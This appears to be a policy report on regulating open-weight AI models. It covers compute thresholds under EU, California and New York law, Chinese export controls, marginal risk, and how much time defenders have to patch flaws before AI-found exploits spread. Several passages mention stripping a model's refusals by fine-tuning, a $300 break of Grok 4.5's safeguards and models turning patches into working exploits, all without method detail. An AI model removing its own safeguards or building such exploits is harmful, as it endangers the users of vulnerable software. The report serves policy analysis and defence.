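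Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower them. If the purpose is to pick out the few most advanced models, the compute threshold should rise as developers train larger ones, but if it is to catch models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. In July 2026 it was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

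Someone who modifies another company's model can become its legal provider. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission will generally presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is high. R1's reasoning stage, including the trial model, used 5.3% as many chip-hours as V3. If another company had downloaded V3 and done the same work, it would have turned an ordinary model into one of the best reasoning models in the world while staying far below the threshold.

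Modifiers often can't tell how much computing the original model took. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, if the original has systemic risk, the modifier can then use a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission can still judge a modification case by case, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

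### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a higher compute threshold and adds a revenue test (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

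Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish a framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments, and only they can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. A company with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations therefore has duties under this part of the law but faces no civil penalty for ignoring them.

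SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". This limits an argument developers use to justify releases, because they can't invoke the exclusion by pointing to a rival's downloadable model that gives the same help.

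The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments made to address opposition raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $106 million, slightly above the original threshold. The state's Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

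Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, and any model distilled from one of them. The amended law dropped the cost test and the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment uses California's definition almost word for word, so the law covers a distilled model only if that model's own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

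Neither state's law clearly covers people who fine-tune a frontier model. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, which seems to leave out a person who downloads a finished model and adds a few hundred dollars of training. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did set a threshold for fine-tuning. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered versions of a covered model fine-tuned with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more. That much computing would cost about $50 million at V3's price per FLOP, so the bill would also have left out nearly everyone who fine-tunes.

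New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

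| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Exemption for open weights | Partial, below the threshold only | None | None |
| Covers a model because its teacher was covered | No | No | No, after amendment |
| Other routes to coverage | Capability or designation | None | None |

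### Where the models fall

Moonshot has published the size of Kimi K3 but not how much text it trained on. With 104.2 billion active parameters, the rule of six gives the number of training tokens at which K3 would cross each line:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104.2 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104.2 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same number would leave K3 about 3% below the EU's threshold, before counting any post-training. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which would put K3 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. K3 is therefore very probably above the EU's threshold and below California's, since reaching the latter would take about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times what DeepSeek used. Only Moonshot can say for certain, so a regulator would have to get the token count from the company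 to prove it.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro probably exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its pretraining alone took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU also counts the compute used for post-training and for generating synthetic data, which would only have to add about 3% to exceed the threshold.

| Model | Weights | Estimated training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
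| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 148.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 147.4 |

These are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. If they are roughly right, the EU presumes systemic risk for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not for Kimi K2.5, which scored six points higher and which anyone can download. Grok 4 is above California's threshold, but K2.5, which is about as capable, is below it. GPT-5 may also be below it, although OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if any of its other models had passed 10²⁶.

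The legislators arguably intended this. In SB 53's findings, they wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. When the legislature passed the bill in September 2025, the best open-weight models were still poor at attacking whole networks. That risk seems less distant now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has broken into two of UK AISI's better-protected networks.

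### Publishers abroad and copies already downloaded

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The pressure this puts on a company depends on how much business it could lose in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services there, and Moonshot wants subscribers and cloud partners around the world. A laboratory that only posted weights and sold nothing would have little reason to respond to the Commission.

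The American states have less leverage. Their attorneys general can sue, but a $1 million fine is less than a fifth of what DeepSeek said V3's training run cost. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. An open-weight model meets that condition when someone runs it there, but the state could have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing with no assets in New York.

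Regulators have more influence over the businesses between the publisher and the user. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and large cloud companies and model-sharing sites would probably remove one that a regulator had declared unlawful. That would substantially reduce ordinary use, because most businesses run open models on someone else's servers, but it wouldn't affect copies on private disks. Legislators could make it illegal to possess or run particular weights, but the police would have to find the copies, and people planning an attack are already willing to break more serious laws.

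Reporting duties also become harder to meet after publication. The publisher of an open model may learn about an attack only from the news, and only if the victim finds out which model the attacker used. California's reportable incidents include death or injury following "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights, a category that is hard to apply when the licence authorises everyone to modify them.

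### American and Chinese policy

The US federal government has no compute threshold of its own. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A Biden-era rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Two months later, in its AI Action Plan, it encouraged American developers to publish open models, on the grounds that these could become global standards.

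Support for open weights in general doesn't extend to Chinese models. According to the consultancy Trivium China, Washington is moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models into the United States, while Beijing is moving to restrict their spread outside China.

Federal testing covers open models in practice, though developers take part voluntarily. CAISI could run only some of its tests on Kimi K3 before release, but it needs no one's consent to test a model once the weights are public. An agency can therefore test any open-weight model after release, and more thoroughly than a closed one, but the results come too late to affect the decision to publish.

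Export controls on chips act earlier, by limiting how much training a developer can do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. The controls are much better at delaying the largest training runs than at preventing dangerous ones. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 84 million H800 chip-hours, or 70 days on 50,000 chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a week on the same chips.

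China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26, with 23 of the 40 in AI. The ban would cover models trained on the country's most sensitive data. According to the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), the restrictions would cover the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

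Those conditions would cover Kimi K3 because of its size and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because of its rank. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the controls would not apply to the published versions of either model. They would still apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters. Oddly, the exemption lets a developer remove a model from the controls by publishing it.

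The controls give the Chinese state a say before a model is published. The draft provides for simplified licensing of open-source exports, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it appeared, pending the final rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, repeats a report from an account affiliated with state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The controls do not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

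So far this looks like supervision rather than a ban. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the interim rule was in force. AsiaOne notes that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. If Beijing came to see open models as a danger to China, it could use the registration process to delay or stop a release, which no American or European authority can currently do to a Chinese company.

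### Replacing the FLOP threshold

The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This tracks the danger most closely, and it would treat K2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet according to their abilities instead of their training costs. The main objection is that capabilities are much harder to measure than FLOPs, and nobody can measure them before training. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the score of the released version or, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the score of a copy with its refusals removed. For open-weight models, they should count the modified copy's score.

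China's draft shows how hard such tests are to define. It would restrict, among others, agents that can split a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success on the subtasks. Unless the final rules specify the tasks, a developer could get a score above or below 90% by choosing easier or harder ones. A model would also stop meeting the draft's top-ten condition once ten better models appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

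A second proposal is to regulate companies by size, measured by revenue. Revenue is easy to check, especially for listed companies, and a revenue threshold spares start-ups and universities. But it suits open weights poorly, because publishing a model brings in little money. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of California's threshold, yet its GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking that the company delayed the release. Using the previous year's revenue also means that a fast-growing company may not be covered for up to a year after it passes the threshold.

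A test based on spending on research computing would cover more open-weight developers. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent well over $100 million in the year that Denain and Wu studied, and $100 million was the threshold for a developer's total computing costs in the first version of New York's law. But DeepSeek, which is private, has never disclosed its total. A spending test would also miss organizations that start from someone else's weights, and as training got cheaper each year, it would cover fewer of the developers that reach any given capability.

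These measures could work better in combination. A low compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, could determine which models must be tested, and the test results could determine which ones need safeguards. That would cover R1, gpt-oss and K2.5, but it would also mean testing many harmless models and burdening some small developers. Developers would still know before training that a test was required, which is the main advantage of counting FLOP, and a poorly chosen threshold would lead to unnecessary tests rather than untested dangerous models. Open-weight models would have to be tested before their weights were published, and the test would have to include an attempt to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

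## Restricting release or preparing for it

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so people who fear what an open model could do have to act before it is released. They can try to stop developers from publishing it, or use the time before release to protect whatever criminals might use it to attack. Some open-weight developers argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers.

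Defenders used their time unevenly in 2026. Mozilla fixed as many security flaws in Firefox in one month as in the previous 14 months, but thousands of flaws that AI had found in other software were still unfixed in November.

### Keeping dangerous models closed

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit whose hacking tasks GLM-5.2 never refused, thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos told reporters that attackers move faster than defenders, according to The Next Web. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

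Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to install security fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Most attacks already target known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, so a model could do a great deal of harm just by making such attacks cheaper.

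Restrictions can be narrower than a ban on open models. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, published by GovAI, argues for targeted controls on certain capabilities, such as limits on who can use a model, filters on its outputs and ways to trace an output back to a user. With open weights, the developer's only such control is deciding whether to publish them.

The main weakness of restriction is that it gets harder every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, so a government trying to restrict that level has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally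 contains traces of uranium.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* lists what nuclear controls required, including a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. Tracking them could hinder large training runs, but it would not affect a project as small as s1, which used about seven chip-hours.

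### Open models as a defence

The best-known example on the other side comes from Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated.

People who favor restricting release and people who favor preparing for it may be thinking of different targets. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, it can send the correction to every user automatically, so one discovery protects all of them. A hospital with old equipment gets no protection until its staff install the fix. Open models can help find flaws in both kinds of system, but they help defenders much more with systems that update automatically.

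Z.ai made a similar argument when it announced GLM-5.3: "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It said the world also needed "an open shield", and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios. The scanning is useful, but Z.ai could do it on its own servers without publishing the weights.

A better reason is that defenders don't need anyone's permission to use a downloaded model. If all the strongest models were closed, a few companies and the governments with power over them would decide who could use AI to protect themselves. In June 2026, for example, American officials briefly cut off some foreign users of Anthropic's models. An open-source security researcher told Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, that restricting access to the best US systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what is coming.

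This concern about power doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is, so evidence about hacking can't refute it. But the concern mainly supports having good open models in general, and a developer could keep publishing those while withholding the occasional model that is unusually good at attacking networks.

### Comparing a model with what attackers already have

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Their test has six parts. The analyst has to:

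- specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how
- estimate the existing risk without open models
- assess how well existing defences deal with it
- show evidence of what the open model adds
- consider how easily defenders could adapt to the addition
- state the assumptions and uncertainties

When they applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research too incomplete to establish how much risk open models added.

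The test is useful because a frightening demonstration may not show any added risk. In July 2026, FAR.AI could break the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300. An open model no more capable than Grok 4.5 would have added little that month to the risk from people with $300 and the skill to do the same. But xAI can repair Grok's safeguards, and the open model would then add much more risk, which an analyst who makes the comparison only at release will miss.

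The comparison also has to account for attackers' skill. Axios reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such models. That suggests a low marginal risk from skilled attackers, who could do the same. It is much weaker evidence of a low risk from people who can't find a bug without help.

The usual objection, which Wallace and colleagues raised over gpt-oss, is that a series of small steps can add up to a large one. Something close to this happened in 2026. GLM-5.2 stalled early in UK AISI's simulated company network, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, released less than five months later, sometimes broke into better-protected simulated networks. A developer could have defended each release along the way as a moderate addition to the previous one.

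OpenAI measures every model against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like this avoids this problem, but eventually every new model looks dangerous, even one that adds nothing to what people can already download. It makes sense to use marginal risk to judge whether withholding a particular model would achieve anything, and a fixed baseline to judge how much danger defenders need to prepare for.

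### Using the lag to adapt

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want governments and companies to do more to reduce the harm a given capability can cause once it has spread.

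Toner adds that the first closed model with a dangerous capability shows what criminals will be able to do later, and calls the time until they can do it an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, pay for defensive software that uses the best available models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Toner offers these as a sketch, not as expert recommendations.

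Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier so that defenders start sooner. Toner supports both approaches, so the disagreement with Papadatos is smaller than it looks. They would both delay some releases, but Toner doesn't expect any delay to last and wants to judge it by what defenders do in the meantime.

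Toner also says the plan might fail if the buffer is too short, several threats arrive at once, or someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is an example of the last possibility, because Z.ai greatly improved its hacking ability without changing the base model. Anyone can now download the result and try to improve it further.

### Calculating preparation time

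Preparation time is the period in which defenders can act before a frontier capability becomes available in open-weight models. It is shorter than the lag if defenders have to wait for access to the closed model:

preparation time = lag − time before defenders get access

Whether it is enough depends on how much work they have to do:

time to spare = preparation time − time to find, fix and install

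Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) judged its equal at hacking, followed about 120 days later, on 16 June. Defenders could use Opus 4.6 in the meantime because Anthropic sold it to the public.

Firefox provides the other numbers. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, so the illustration allows 30 days to find and fix a large batch. TokenFeed's *AI turns security patches into exploits before your IT team finishes coffee* gives 18 days as the time between the publication of one fix and its arrival on most users' computers. The second column shows an invented organization that gets access a month late and takes two months each to fix and install:

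| | Firefox | Slower organization (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 120 days | 120 days |
| Wait for access | 0 days | 30 days |
| Find and fix | 30 days | 60 days |
| Install | 18 days | 60 days |
| Time to spare | 72 days | −30 days |

The Firefox column is optimistic. Mozilla did that work with Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, and fixing 423 bugs doesn't mean none are left. Firefox also updates itself, which TokenFeed describes as the best case for defenders.

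Whether an organization finishes in time depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up. If one caught up in 64 days, as K3.1 Pro did on a general index, Firefox would finish 16 days early and the slower organization would finish 86 days late. With the seven-month lag that UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on its simulated network, both would finish in time.

Early access gives defenders more time to prepare. If they get access a month before the public, the wait for access becomes minus 30 days, and the slower organization in the table would finish 30 days early.

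### Whether defenders are fast enough

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after the programme began.

Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla made 423 fixes in April, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers credit both more capable models and their own better techniques for steering them and filtering out false reports. Other organizations shouldn't expect the same result from access to a strong model alone.

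Most other software has no team like Mozilla's. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

The true share of bugs fixed is probably higher. Mozilla fixed more bugs in April alone than the whole ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger must omit many fixes, unless most of Mozilla's bugs came from other sources. Some reports may also have been too recent to have led to a fix. Still, a backlog of thousands suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. If so, offers of more scanning, including Z.ai's, will help less than paying people to write, check and install fixes.

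Fixing a flaw also creates a danger, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of open-source code to see what changed, and then attack people who haven't updated. Turning a fix into an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of them. It did the same for eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Axios reports that the longest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours.

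Open models can now do this too, as Ament and colleagues showed in October 2026 with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which cost $1,000 each. A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), says each attack took 12 to 48 hours.

Mozilla had already moved from monthly to weekly updates, but that still left a gap between publishing a fix and releasing it. If a published fix waits seven days for the next release and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for at least five days. According to the Russian report, every attack also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. If that is right, GLM-5.3 can find some flaws on its own, and hiding fixes until release wouldn't fully solve the problem.

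A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after Epoch AI spent around $100,000. This suggests that an attacker's costs depend heavily on how a company builds and updates its software, though one failure doesn't prove that Chrome is safe. Epoch AI advises developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

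Open-weight developers can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai spent its two-week delay evaluating GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But one Firefox fix took 18 days to reach most users, so even a partner that found and fixed a flaw on the first day might not have protected its customers before the delay ended.

### Why biology needs a longer warning

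Defences against biological attacks take much longer to build. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against many pathogens. One company could quickly add screening software to its ordering system, but an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen. The other measures require factories, clinical trials or public institutions.

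The COVID-19 vaccines show how long vaccine development takes even in an emergency. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first vaccine to complete a large trial almost eleven months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast, and most of the world then had to wait for doses. If open models trail closed ones by four to six months in biology, as they do in other fields, a vaccine programme that started when a closed model first became dangerous would finish long after an open model had caught up.

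Preparation for biological threats therefore has to start from a forecast. Toner argued in 2025 that it was already time to start preparing, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Governments that started then would have had well over a year by December 2026, enough time to build stockpiles and tighten screening but probably not to develop a universal flu vaccine.

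Delaying open releases is worth more in biology than in software security because defences take longer to develop. Two extra months would help a browser maker a lot but a vaccine developer very little, while a year or two could help both. Restriction also burdens ordinary users less in biology, since few need specialised knowledge of pathogens.

### Slowing the closed laboratories

Another way to gain time is to slow the development of frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can be used to improve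 AI. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

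The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is small because Anthropic's researchers are still working during the six-week delay, so they can start the training run with better methods.

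Amodei's proposed waiting periods would do more. During such a period, a company couldn't use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
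|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. It uses the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that slowing down is inadequate and that he wants the companies to stop.

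These estimates are about when the most advanced capabilities arrive, which matters for keeping control of AI. They don't show whether defenders would get more preparation time against open models. That depends on how much open developers rely on closed ones:

new lag = old lag − delay × (1 − share of the delay passed on)

Suppose open models lag closed ones by 120 days, and every leading closed laboratory starts its next model six weeks late. If open developers can make progress only by copying closed models, they will also fall six weeks behind schedule, and the lag will stay at 120 days. If they don't depend on closed models at all, the lag will shrink to 78 days. If half the delay passes on to them, the lag will be 99 days. A delay before training lengthens the lag only if it slows open developers more than closed ones.

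The true share is unknown, but in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it matters most for this kind of slowdown. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to reduce. If closed laboratories made their models harder to distil while slowing down, open developers would be less able to catch up.

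In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried about losing ground. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival with an equally capable model. The United States could therefore slow down and still keep up or pull ahead again. This is a reasonable argument about the race between countries, but the computing advantage doesn't stop a Chinese developer from reaching a level of hacking ability that closed models have already passed, so defenders could lose preparation time even if the United States kept its overall lead.

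An agreement that also slowed Chinese developers would avoid the problem. Lifland favours pausing AI research to negotiate one, arguing that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

Delaying a model's release is much better for defenders than delaying its training. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, defenders had a finished model to work with, and competitors couldn't easily collect its answers. Postponing a training run gives defenders no new tool, although it may give them more time to work through the flaws already reported.
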